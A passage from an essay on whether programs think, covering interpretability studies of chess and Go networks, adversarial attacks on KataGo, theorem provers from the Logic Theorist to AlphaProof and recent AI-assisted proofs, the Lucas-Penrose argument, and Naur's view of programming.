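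The farmer might instead seed a cloud with silver iodide, which, if it worked, would bring real rain by artificial means. The philosopher John Haugeland made this distinction with diamonds. An imitation diamond, such as a glass one, only looks like a diamond, while a synthetic diamond is a real diamond that people have made. He held that the field of artificial intelligence aimed for synthetic intelligence, and that it "wants only the genuine article: machines with minds", as quoted in the reference article *Chinese room*.

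Jewellers can tell diamonds from imitations because they know that a diamond is carbon in a particular crystal structure. Diamond conducts heat unusually well, so a quick test with a heat probe rules out most imitations, though moissanite, a different crystal, can pass it. A laboratory can still tell the two apart. Researchers can examine a program in as much detail as they like, but they haven't agreed on what structure would make its thinking genuine.

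The answer may also differ from one output to another. A valid proof written by Claude is a real proof whether or not Claude thinks. But if Claude writes that it is delighted to help, the sentence is true only if something is delighted, and writing it is no more evidence of delight than beating a kettle is evidence of a storm.

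## What has been found inside game-playing programs

To find out whether a chess program copies more than the results of thought, researchers have to examine how it gets from a position to a move. In the last few years they have done this with programs that taught themselves to play. The findings can be compared with earlier psychological studies of how people choose their moves.

### What a master sees in five seconds

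De Groot asked masters to analyse positions aloud and found no large difference between masters and weaker players in how many moves they considered or how far ahead they looked. Masters were better at picking the right moves to consider, while weaker players spent a lot of time analysing bad ones.

A memory test did separate the two groups. De Groot showed players an unfamiliar position for five seconds or less and asked them to set it up again. Masters and grandmasters typically placed 23 or 24 of 25 pieces correctly, and weaker players did much worse. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon repeated the test with a master, a good club player and a beginner. On middle-game positions from real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly after one look, the club player eight and the beginner four.

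Chase and Simon then placed the pieces at random. The master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. So the master did not have a better memory in general. Chase and Simon concluded that masters recognise familiar groups of four or five pieces, which they called chunks, and remember about five chunks instead of more than 20 separate pieces. They thought it "no mistake of language" for a master to say that he sees the right move.

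Three players is a very small sample, and later experiments found that strong players keep a small advantage even on random positions. The main result has held up, however, and a common estimate is that a master knows about 50,000 chunks. This supports Dreyfus's view that masters see what matters before they start calculating moves, though a computer could store patterns too.

### How AlphaZero learns

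AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, works roughly like this. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each legal move and an estimate of how the game will end. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses both:

1. The program follows a line of moves from the current position. It prefers moves that the network rates highly or that have turned out well so far.
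2. When it reaches a position it has not yet examined, the network estimates the result from there.
3. The program passes this estimate back up the line and updates its average for each move along the way.
4. After many rounds, it plays the move it has tried most often.

The network begins with random numbers, so at first it contains no information about good play. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes how it improves by playing against itself, with 800 rounds of search for each move. If the network gives a knight move a probability of 10 per cent, but the search tries that move in 480 of the 800 rounds, training pushes the network's figure towards 60 per cent. Training also pushes the network's estimate of the game's result towards the actual result. The next search then starts from better guesses and produces better games for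 training.

AlphaZero's programmers gave it the rules of chess, the layout of its network, a search method and a training procedure, but no human games, piece values or advice about king safety. So the program cannot be replaying its makers' thoughts about chess. By contrast, even Samuel's draughts program could use only the features he had chosen for it.

### Human concepts in a network that saw no human games

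McGrath and colleagues, who included the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, tested whether AlphaZero had arrived at ideas that human players use. They trained probes, simple formulas for predicting a fact about the position from the numbers inside the network. If a probe can predict king safety from the network's tenth layer but not from the raw position, the network has probably computed something close to king safety by that layer.

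Some of the concepts came from the handwritten evaluation function of an old version of Stockfish, and the researchers defined another 116 themselves, such as forks and pins. They trained most probes on 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on others. A score of 1 meant perfect prediction, and 0 meant no better than always guessing the average. Probes for Stockfish's overall evaluation scored very low near the start of the network's training, but above 0.75 once it was well trained. AlphaZero's own evaluations depended mostly on material at first, and king safety and mobility became important later. A probe could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, so the network took some account of the opponent's next move before any search began.

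In 12 of the probes' worst mistakes, the prediction favoured White more than Stockfish's formula did, and in every one of those positions White could take Black's queen. The formula can ignore this because Stockfish's search follows captures to the end. The probe had apparently picked up information about the capture that is present in AlphaZero's network but left out of the formula.

Probes found little trace of other concepts, including several about pawns. More seriously, a probe finds only a correlation. It might be detecting something that usually accompanies king safety, or information that the network never uses.

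### Changing one square and watching the move

Researchers have to interfere with a network to find out whether it uses what it represents. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) did this with Leela in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They kept its search switched off, so the network had to choose a move in a single pass. Leela's network keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares.

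In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to capture it, and a rook then gives checkmate on h4. The network finds the knight move. It might simply have learned that such sacrifices often work, or it might represent the rook's later move to h4. The researchers tested this as follows:

1. They changed the position slightly, for example by adding a piece, so that the right move no longer looked so good to the network.
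2. They ran the network on both versions and recorded its internal numbers.
3. They ran it on the original again, but at one layer they replaced the numbers for a single square with those from the changed version.
4. They measured how far the probability of the right move fell.

Researchers tested a chess network on about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker network did not. They replaced the network's internal numbers for individual squares with those from an altered version of the puzzle. Doing this for the destination of the player's second move had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the right first move from 50 to 13 per cent. Excluding the altered square and the destination of the first move, the most important other square in each puzzle had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50 to about 37 per cent. A probe could also predict the destination of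 the second move from the network's internal numbers with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent on an untrained copy of the network.

Jenner and colleagues changed the network's choice by altering its representation of a move that nobody had played yet. This is good evidence that the network represents the game and uses that representation, which was the most promising standard for deciding whether a process is of the right kind.

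The earlier researchers deliberately chose hard puzzles that the network got right, and they did not test whether it compares different lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that it does consider several lines and can process information up to seven moves ahead, though this varies a great deal with the position.

### Solutions that the network finds and drops

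Looking ahead does not always decide the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would have chosen if it had stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the right move ranked first at a middle layer but not at the end. Nearly nine in ten involved a sacrifice, which the network usually replaced with a quiet move.

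The same experiments Jenner and colleagues had used showed that the network was still looking ahead in these puzzles, but later layers seemed to override this by favouring safe play. When the researchers adjusted the network's internal numbers so that the opponent's threats had less influence on its moves, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had dropped.

In 97 per cent of these puzzles, Leela's estimate of the result was better after the sacrifice or other correct move than after the move it chose. Human players also find sacrifices and then reject them, but usually because they have come to doubt that the sacrifice works. The full engine can often correct the network's mistake by searching. The finding doesn't refute the evidence for look-ahead, but it means that discovering a reasoning process inside a network is not enough to predict what the network will do.

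### Grandmaster play without a search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network could play chess without a built-in search algorithm. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish score every legal move, which produced about 15 billion scores. They then trained a network to predict these scores. In a game, the network plays the legal move it rates highest.

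The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. The table compares it with other programs, using ratings from a tournament among the programs. Those ratings are not on the same scale as ratings against people.

| Program | Search | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | none | 2299 | 95.4% |
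| AlphaZero, value network only | none beyond the next move | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | 400 rounds | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, value network only | none beyond the next move | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | 400 rounds | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, as used for the training scores | yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

These networks play well without search, though search still helps a lot. Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions had appeared in the new network's training data, so it was not looking up stored answers. Halpern's phrase "flash-frozen product of thinking" fits this network better than it fits AlphaZero, because the network learned from years' worth of Stockfish's calculations. But those calculations were done by a machine, and the network can judge positions that Stockfish never scored.

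Critics can no longer dismiss every strong chess program as "just searching", but they might say that this one just recognises patterns. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found some support for that in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They probed the same network for six ideas from chess manuals, such as control of the centre. The probes were up to 85 per cent accurate in the early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent accurate in the deeper ones. The researchers also tried positions from Chess960, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start. Accuracy for knight outposts (well-protected advanced squares for a knight) fell from 84 to 72 per cent with their best method. They concluded that the network relies on memorised patterns rather than abstract understanding.

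That conclusion is too strong. Those probes were trained on ordinary chess, so they may have failed to transfer to Chess960 even if the network's grasp of the idea did transfer. Chase and Simon's experiments with random boards showed that human masters rely on familiar patterns too. The better evidence is that the network plays Chess960 much worse than ordinary chess, at closer to amateur level. Grandmasters also lose their opening knowledge in Chess960, but they still play above amateur level.

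### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

If AlphaZero has ideas that people lack, people might be able to learn them. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) compared the lines of play AlphaZero preferred with worse lines from the same search. They looked for patterns in the network's internal numbers that were consistently stronger along the preferred lines. They kept a pattern only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from positions that exemplified it, and if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human ones.

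In one example, a grandmaster chose the natural move, bishop to e3. AlphaZero instead plays the bishop to g5 and retreats it to e3 when Black attacks it by moving a pawn to h6. This gives Black an extra pawn move, but the move weakens the black king. White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and have the better position. If the pawn were still on h7, the same sacrifice would lose.

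Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve puzzles based on these patterns. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles of the same kinds. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved. One went from none to five out of 12, while another improved only slightly, from six out of 16 to seven out of 15.

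The sample was tiny, and no grandmaster studied unrelated puzzles for comparison. Answers were also counted as correct only if they matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may partly have learned to look for strange moves. Even if the lessons worked as intended, people can learn from things that don't think, including endgame tablebases. But a tablebase only gives the result of each position. In this study, the network's internal patterns also determined which positions were grouped together, and the players seem to have learned something from the grouping.

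### Penrose's blocked position

The physicist Roger Penrose, who believes that human understanding exceeds anything a computer can do, composed a chess position to illustrate the difference. White has only a king and four pawns against a much larger black force, but most of Black's pieces are stuck behind pawns. Black's three bishops can move, but they are all on squares of the same colour and cannot give checkmate by themselves. Futility Closet's *black and white 256* (2020) quotes Penrose as saying that a human will quickly see that neither side can win, while a chess computer counts the pieces and predicts a win for Black.

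According to ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness?*, the Penrose Institute said that the bishops force a computer into a search that all the computing power on Earth could not complete. The Institute also suggested that White might trick Black into losing. ChessBase considers that far-fetched, because Black would have to cooperate, but agrees that White can draw very easily.

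An engine can also draw without completing the search. In *Penrose Puzzle*, an online discussion among chess programmers, Dann Corbit guessed that every strong engine would give the position the wrong score but still draw it in an actual game. White only has to avoid releasing the black pieces, and a search soon finds that releasing them loses. Another contributor pointed out that a simple check would show that only the bishops and the white king matter. A computer could then work out every position with those four pieces in about a tenth of a second. Programmers have little reason to add such a check, because it would slow the engine down in ordinary games.

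Some networks recognise positions of this type without a special rule. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) shows a network that found the only drawing move in a different blocked position and correctly judged the game a draw. Penrose's position therefore exposes a gap in some engines' evaluation functions, but not a limit on what a computer can work out.

### The ring that beats Go programs

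In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, a Go program built on the same principles as AlphaZero, plays far better than any person. Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat KataGo.

The attacker learned to let KataGo surround some of its stones, so that KataGo's own stones formed a ring. It then surrounded the ring from outside, and KataGo did not defend the ring until it was too late. The attacker won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, and could still win when KataGo used ten million rounds of search for each move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to use the same strategy without a computer's help and comfortably beat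 several superhuman programs.

KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a retrained attacker still won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 version. The developers then trained KataGo on that attacker's games too, but a new attacker won 56 per cent against the May 2024 version, which was searching much more deeply. The attackers had varied the shapes inside the ring, but a human player could easily handle all of them.

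### What such a failure shows

KataGo attacks and defends ordinary groups better than any professional, in positions that have never occurred before. It is therefore hard to believe that it has no concept of a group in danger and has only picked up habits that usually work.

Or KataGo may just have a blind spot, as people do. In 2006 Kramnik, then world champion, overlooked that the program Deep Fritz was threatening checkmate on the next move, and nobody concluded that he did not understand checkmate. But no opponent could make Kramnik repeat his mistake, whereas an attacker can make KataGo repeat its mistake again and again. A closer comparison is the illusion in which two equal lines look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other has them pointing inwards, which fools people just as reliably. People can check the lines with a ruler, however. KataGo's search should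 provide a similar check, but ten million rounds of it were not enough to prevent the mistake.

The most likely explanation is that KataGo has a different concept from ours. It may have learned to judge whether stones are safe in a way that works for lines and clumps but fails when the stones form a circle. A person who has learned to count the empty points around a group can do it for any shape. That is a real difference in understanding, but the comparison is a little unfair because the attacker practised against an opponent that could not learn between games, and nobody has searched for a human player's weaknesses in that way.

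### Which positions the findings help

AlphaZero's training is evidence against Halpern's claim that a program's intelligence is always its makers' past thinking, and the grandmasters' results add a little more. Searle could accept all these results, because he would say that Leela doesn't understand the numbers for h4, however much they affect its move. Gelernter could accept them too, since none of them suggests that a chess network cares whether it wins.

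The experiments on Leela are most useful to people who judge whether a program thinks by its internal process. Leela's moves alone could not have shown whether its network was looking ahead or recognising a familiar kind of sacrifice. In at least some positions, the network works out its move from what it represents, which is a better reason to say that it thinks than any number of victories.

KataGo's defeats are awkward for Simon, because they show that a program that beats every professional at ordinary Go can still fall for a trap an amateur would avoid. But the attackers found the weakness by playing games and didn't need to understand the network. Someone who judges by performance can therefore take the defeats into account, as long as performance includes how a program would play against unusual opponents as well as its results so far.

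The researchers designed these experiments without first agreeing on what "thinking" means, as we would expect if the verbal view is right. They still disagree about how far the networks rely on memorised patterns, but more experiments could settle that.

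## Theorem provers: finding a proof and understanding it

Unlike a chess engine's winning move, a proof consists of reasons. Even so, printing a correct proof doesn't show that a program understands why the theorem is true, because a student can recite a memorised proof without understanding it. But theorem provers often find proofs that nobody has written down before, and it is less obvious that anything could do that without understanding them.

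### The Logic Theorist

In January 1956 Herbert Simon told a class that he and Allen Newell had invented a thinking machine over Christmas. He meant the Logic Theorist, which they were developing with Cliff Shaw. It started from the statement it had to prove and worked backwards using three methods:

1. Substitution: look for an axiom or earlier theorem that becomes the goal when other expressions replace its variables.
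2. Detachment: to prove B, look for a theorem of the form "A implies B", then try to prove A.
3. Chaining: to prove "A implies C", look for a theorem "A implies B", then try to prove "B implies C".

One of the program's goals was to prove "(p implies not-p) implies not-p". *Principia Mathematica* has the axiom "(A or A) implies A". Substituting not-p for A gives "(not-p or not-p) implies not-p". In *Principia*, "p implies q" is shorthand for "not-p or q", so the program could rewrite "not-p or not-p" as "p implies not-p" and reach the goal.

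The Logic Theorist proved 38 theorems. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it tried 51, but Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote in their 1957 paper that they gave it the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia*. They contrasted its methods with what they called the British Museum algorithm, which generates every possible proof until the right one appears. The Logic Theorist was far more selective because it only tried steps that matched the form of its goal, which it could do without knowing what "implies" means.

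### A triangle and its mirror image

A famous proof in geometry looks much more like insight. It shows that if sides AB and AC of a triangle ABC are equal, the angles at B and C are equal too. Schoolbooks often prove this by drawing a line from A to the middle of the base and comparing the two halves. In the fourth century, Pappus of Alexandria proved it without an extra line by comparing the triangle with its own mirror image, as if someone had picked it up and turned it over.

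A program can find this proof by working backwards:

1. The goal is to show that angle B equals angle C. Matching angles of congruent triangles are equal, so it would be enough to find two congruent triangles in which B matches C.
2. The figure contains only one triangle. Nothing in the rules requires the two triangles to be different, so the program tries matching ABC with itself in another order.
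3. Two orders match B with C. One matches A with B, B with C, and C with A. It requires AB to equal BC, which the program hasn't been told, so it abandons this branch.
4. The other order matches A with itself and swaps B and C. AB then has to equal AC, and AC has to equal AB, which are both given. The angle between these sides is A in each case.
5. Two sides and the angle between them match, so the triangles are congruent and angle B equals angle C.

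People find the proof ingenious because they think of congruent triangles as two separate shapes, a habit the program doesn't have. The schoolbook proof would be harder for the program, because it would have to choose which of infinitely many new lines to draw. A proof that takes a person insight may therefore take a program only a short search. McDermott would add that human insight might also be a quick search that we are unaware of.

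Many accounts, including Hofstadter's in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, credit the discovery to a geometry program that Herbert Gelernter built at IBM. But Marvin Minsky said in a 1981 *New Yorker* profile that he had found the proof himself in 1956, while working through the steps of a planned geometry program on paper. Gelernter's program didn't run until 1959, so the surprise people attribute to the machine was probably Minsky's. A mathematician simulating a program by hand might guide it without noticing, although the steps above need no guidance.

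Unlike the Logic Theorist, Gelernter's program stored coordinates for a diagram and dropped any subgoal that was false in it. If two angles were clearly unequal in the diagram, it didn't try to prove them equal. It therefore used a representation of the figure, as well as the form of the sentences, to decide what to try. This is a better reason to credit it with a little understanding than the elegance of any proof. Still, if AB were slightly longer than AC, a person who had pictured the triangle turning over could see that the angle at C must be larger than the angle at B, while the search above would only fail to find a match.

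### The four-colour theorem and the Robbins problem

The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer's help. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest such map. Working largely by hand, they showed that it must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. The computer then checked that each arrangement could be replaced with a simpler one, and that any four-colouring of the resulting smaller map led to a four-colouring of the original. The smallest map that supposedly needed five colours could therefore be coloured with four, and this contradiction shows that no map needs five.

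The computer took about 1,200 hours, and no mathematician could check all its work by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians were now relying on something like an experiment. The mathematician Paul Halmos complained that he had learned little from the proof and compared the computer to an oracle. Appel and Haken, however, recalled that their program had begun to combine the tricks they had taught it in cleverer ways than they would have tried, and said that it had in a sense surpassed them in some of the "intellectual" parts of the work. But they had devised the proof's strategy, and the computer's largest contribution was checking cases.

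In the Robbins problem, a program found the proof itself. Herbert Robbins asked in the 1930s whether three rules are enough to produce all the laws of Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Two of them say that the order and grouping of terms joined by "or" make no difference. The third is:

not( not(x or y) or not(x or not-y) ) = x

This is easy to check for true and false statements. If x is true, both inner brackets are true, their negations are false, and the whole expression is true. If x is false, one of the two negations is true whatever y is, so the whole expression is false. Deriving every other law from these three rules was much harder, and good mathematicians had failed for sixty years.

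In October 1996, EQP, a program that William McCune wrote at Argonne National Laboratory, found a proof after about eight days of replacing equal expressions with each other. *The New York Times* reported it as a sign of reasoning power and, using almost exactly Simon's standard, remarked that people would have called the proof creative if a human had thought of it.

The proof was short enough to check by hand, but its expressions were so deeply nested that the mathematician Louis Kauffman, who wanted to know why the proof worked, invented a new notation to follow it. EQP's search did not depend on such an explanation, since it went on to the next equation in the same way whether or not the last one had been illuminating. Its success on a problem that defeated experts shows that it could search powerfully, but is weak evidence of understanding.

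### How AlphaProof learned from Lean

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, replaced most of the hand-written guidance with training. It worked roughly as follows:

1. A language model translated about a million mathematical problems from ordinary prose into Lean. Some translations changed the problem, but they still gave AlphaProof definite statements to prove or disprove.
2. A neural network proposed possible next steps and estimated how promising each line of proof was. A tree search used its suggestions, much as AlphaZero's search uses its network.
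3. Lean rejected invalid steps and confirmed any finished proof.
4. Training made the network more likely to propose the kinds of step that had led to proofs.
5. For a very difficult problem, the system generated many variations of it, tried to prove those, and trained on the results before returning to the original.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved completely. A companion program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal. People had translated the problems into Lean beforehand, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants have nine hours for all six problems.

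AlphaProof's practice on variations of a problem resembles a method mathematicians use deliberately. It also makes AlphaProof harder to compare with a memorising student, because the practice problems were new and Lean checked its attempts without needing a human solution. But the training rewarded proofs only for being valid and short. A proof based on a general idea got no more reward than one of the same length that happened to work after thousands of failed attempts, so the training didn't directly favour understanding.

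### Results that people have not yet digested

Olympiad problems have known solutions, but the Riemann hypothesis had been open since 1859 when Levent Alpöge proved it with Claude in November 2026. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the hypothesis places all the non-trivial zeros of a function that encodes the primes on one line. This gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

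Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) points out that the 17 million lines are probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Alpöge supplied the initial plan, to combine two ideas that he had seen work together in a simpler setting. Claude then carried the argument into areas he knew much less well. Even Alpöge, the person who knows the proof best, does not yet understand all of it, and he says that Claude is the expert on those parts.

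On the day of the announcement, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were. A readable proof about the Euler equations, which describe the flow of a fluid without friction, ranked as the most digested. A proof about the related Navier–Stokes equations came second; its strategy was clear, but the paper still needed to be written properly. The Riemann proof came last because nobody had yet extracted its strategy from the code.

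An undigested proof can be short, and people can digest a proof that an AI found. In December an internal Claude model settled the invariant subspace problem. Antipov (2026) reports in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* that the paper with the solution is only five pages long. An operator is a rule that moves every point of a space in a regular way. A rotation of ordinary space, for example, maps the line it turns around to itself. The problem asks whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, a space with lengths and angles like ours, must also map some smaller closed part of the space into itself. The model showed that the answer is no by constructing an operator that maps no such part into itself.

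*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt the Lean version and ran it through three independent checkers. The auditors also confirmed that the formal statement was about Hilbert spaces. Mathematicians already had counterexamples for Banach spaces, a broader class, so a valid proof about those would not have solved the problem. According to the audit, Anthropic's researchers had read and confirmed the model's argument and improved its presentation. People can therefore study the idea, but this doesn't tell them whether the model understood it.

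### Whose understanding the mathematicians want

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Tao and 24 other Fields medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. They write that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insights, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn them. They fear that companies racing to produce answers will leave no time for that discussion and simplification.

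The medallists' complaint is about what people understand. Peter Scholze, one of the signatories, says in a University of Edinburgh report on an earlier declaration that the goal of mathematical research is human understanding. Someone could agree with the medallists' whole statement and still believe that Claude understands its proofs perfectly, or could think that Claude understands nothing and still welcome the proofs as useful tools.

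In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check step by step, from an intelligible proof, which shows people what makes the theorem true. The two used to go together because no mathematician could produce an enormously complicated logical proof without first grasping its main ideas. So a correct proof is good evidence of understanding in a person, but not necessarily in a machine that can try millions of steps without getting tired or lost.

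De Toffoli and Duede conclude that a formally certified answer isn't yet a real solution. This depends partly on how they define "solution", since everyone agrees that the certified theorem is true. They also acknowledge the opposite problem, where an argument conveys a great idea but doesn't quite prove the result.

Understanding can even come from an attempt that proves nothing. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, describes trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about eleven. He wrote down the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those, and so on:

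1, 8, 27, 64, 125

7, 19, 37, 61

12, 18, 24

6, 6

He found that repeatedly taking differences of nth powers always leads to a row of the same number, n! (for cubes, 3 × 2 × 1 = 6). He never turned this into a proof of Fermat's theorem, but when teachers later introduced difference sequences, he understood them much better. Gowers uses the story to explain why he agrees with the medallists that people learn by working on problems. He still didn't sign, because many good mathematicians, himself included, care about solving problems at least as much as about the concepts they develop along the way.

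Gowers also leads a group that had hoped to make computers prove interesting theorems by studying how people prove them. He now says language models can prove such theorems without the group's insights. This makes it less likely that a prover has to think the way his group believed mathematicians do, but Block's Martian example already showed that something can think without thinking as humans do.

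The program committee of STOC 2027, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires each submission to include a video in which one of the authors explains the work. The committee believes that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Under this rule, a correct result is not enough evidence that even a human author understands it. An explanation is better evidence, though an author could rehearse one that a model had written.

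Others think the demand for understanding is too strict or too vague. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician who works at Google DeepMind, argues that understanding is relative, because mathematicians routinely use theorems whose proofs they haven't fully digested. He is right that nobody understands everything they use, but a mathematician who relies on an undigested theorem usually understands the argument it helps complete. Nguyen's point shows that a prover could have partial understanding, so its defenders need to show only that it understands some of its proof.

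Alpöge goes further than Nguyen's defence and credits Claude with mastery. His most striking example is Claude's suggestion about how long a chain of constructions in the proof should be. Lean couldn't have supplied this, because it checks steps and doesn't propose plans. A good suggestion about the plan is better evidence of understanding than one more valid line. But Alpöge was describing the moments that amazed him, and it is hard to say how much this one shows without knowing how many of Claude's plans failed.

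### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Some philosophers have argued that no machine could match human mathematical understanding, whatever it proved. The Oxford philosopher John Lucas published the argument in 1961, and Roger Penrose, who also composed the blocked chess position, later developed it in two books. It starts from Kurt Gödel's theorem of 1931 about formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules that a machine could apply. The argument runs as follows:

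1. Suppose a machine can prove exactly the same statements of arithmetic as a particular mathematician. Those statements are the theorems of some formal system, F.
2. Gödel showed how to construct a statement of arithmetic, G, that is true exactly when F contains no proof of G.
3. If F contained a proof of G, G would be false. F could also confirm that the proof existed, because checking a proof is mechanical, and would then contradict itself.
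4. So if F is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, it contains no proof of G. G is therefore true.
5. The mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that G is true, but the machine can't prove it.
6. So the mathematician can do something the machine can't. The same argument works against any other machine.

Turing had answered a version of this argument in 1950. He accepted that every machine has such limits, but pointed out that people had asserted without proof that the human intellect has none. People often give wrong answers too, so he thought we shouldn't be too pleased when a machine gives one. And someone who outwits one machine hasn't outwitted them all, because a second machine might prove the statement that the first couldn't.

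The philosopher C. H. Whiteley showed that a person can easily be put in the machine's position, using the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. Everyone else can see that it is true and say so, but this doesn't show that they understand more than Lucas does.

A more serious objection is that the fourth step establishes only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that too. In 1986 the computer scientist Natarajan Shankar even used a proof checker to verify Gödel's theorem. To assert G itself, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected in 1960 that people may not be able to know this about a system complicated enough to describe their own mathematical abilities. A mathematician can also be confident that a system is consistent and be wrong. Gottlob Frege, a great logician,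 thought the axioms of his system were secure until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them in 1902.

Lucas replied that human inconsistencies are only slips, which we correct when we notice them, whereas an inconsistent formal system would prove anything. But a machine can also correct slips, as modern provers regularly do when they withdraw a step that Lean rejects. The output of such a machine, including its mistakes, need not be the theorems of any consistent system. Penrose answered by considering only what mathematicians would accept after the most careful reflection. But they would still need to know which formal system matched those beliefs and that it was consistent, and the argument gives them no way to find out.

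Even if the argument worked, it would show only that any given machine falls short of human understanding somewhere, not that theorem provers understand nothing. A person who can't follow the proof of Gödel's theorem may still understand why the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal.

### What a checker can certify

Gödel's theorem also limits how certain people who check proofs can be. Two of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, but the Lean and Mathlib communities note that this guarantee assumes that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is itself sound. Mathematicians have excellent reasons to accept that assumption, but they can't remove every assumption by adding another checker.

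Given a correct formal statement, a checker certifies that the theorem follows from the axioms, but it doesn't record how the prover found the proof. It would accept the same file from Alpöge, from Claude, from a program running the British Museum algorithm or from someone who had copied it. Shannon's dictionary of chess moves leaves the same gap between appearance and mechanism, but here the doubt is about understanding rather than whether the answer is right.

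Asking a prover to explain its proof in ordinary language, as the STOC committee asks authors to do, may not close the gap between finding a proof and understanding it, because the explanation can describe a different argument. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's announced Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. Lean accepted the code, but this did not show whether the written argument worked. The prose can't be assumed to describe the formal proof reliably, and there is even less reason to assume that it describes what happened inside the model.

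Tasks that a model could not complete with a stored or lucky proof would be more informative. A researcher could remove one assumption from a theorem and ask the model where its proof now fails, or ask which of its ideas would still work for a related problem. A person who understands a proof can usually answer such questions quickly. Mathematicians got an informal look at a similar ability in November 2026, when Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. According to Torres, several people had reported problems within about eight hours, which they had found with the help of AI models. Following an unfamiliar argument well enough to find where it fails is a large part of what mathematicians mean by understanding it. In this case, however, people were guiding the models and choosing which objections to pass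 on.

Alpöge expects someone to find a much shorter version of his proof soon. If Claude found it by recognising which of the 17 million lines depend on a few central ideas and which are routine, that would be much stronger evidence that Claude understands the proof than Lean's certificate is.

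## Code generators: working code and knowledge of the program

A mathematician can rely on a theorem whose proof is correct but unreadable, but a company has to keep changing even working code as prices, laws and customers change, so somebody needs to know how the program works. A code generator might have that knowledge, or it might only produce code that looks as if its author had it, and changing the task should show which is true.

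### Naur's theory of a program

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is a "theory", by which he meant the programmers' knowledge of how the program deals with some part of the world and why they wrote it as they did. The code and its documentation record only part of this knowledge.

One of his examples is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a particular machine. One group had written a good compiler, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. The second group had the compiler's full text, notes on its design and personal advice from the first group. Even so, in several major cases it proposed additions that ignored what the compiler could already do, although the documentation discussed this at length. The first group spotted the problem instantly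 and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the compiler without the first group's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but their many additions had stopped it from working as intended.

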